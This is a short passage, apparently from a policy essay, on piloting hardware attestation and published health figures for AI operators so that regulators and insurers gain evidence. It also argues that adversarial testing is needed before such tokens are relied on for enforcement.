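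Early use would also produce the data that regulators and insurers lack. An operator could publish its health figures alongside records of later incidents, so that outsiders could check whether the figures helped predict them. Baker and colleagues likewise call for pilot programmes, including voluntary commitments by companies, and for outside teams to attack the proposed systems.

A cooperative operator could do much of this with ordinary monitoring, at lower cost and without a TEE. Attestation is worth the extra expense only if someone outside the company will act on the result, for example a buyer that stops sending requests when a server fails its checks. A successful pilot with honest operators would be little evidence of how the system performs against one that wants to cheat, so a regulator would need adversarial tests before relying on the same tokens for enforcement.
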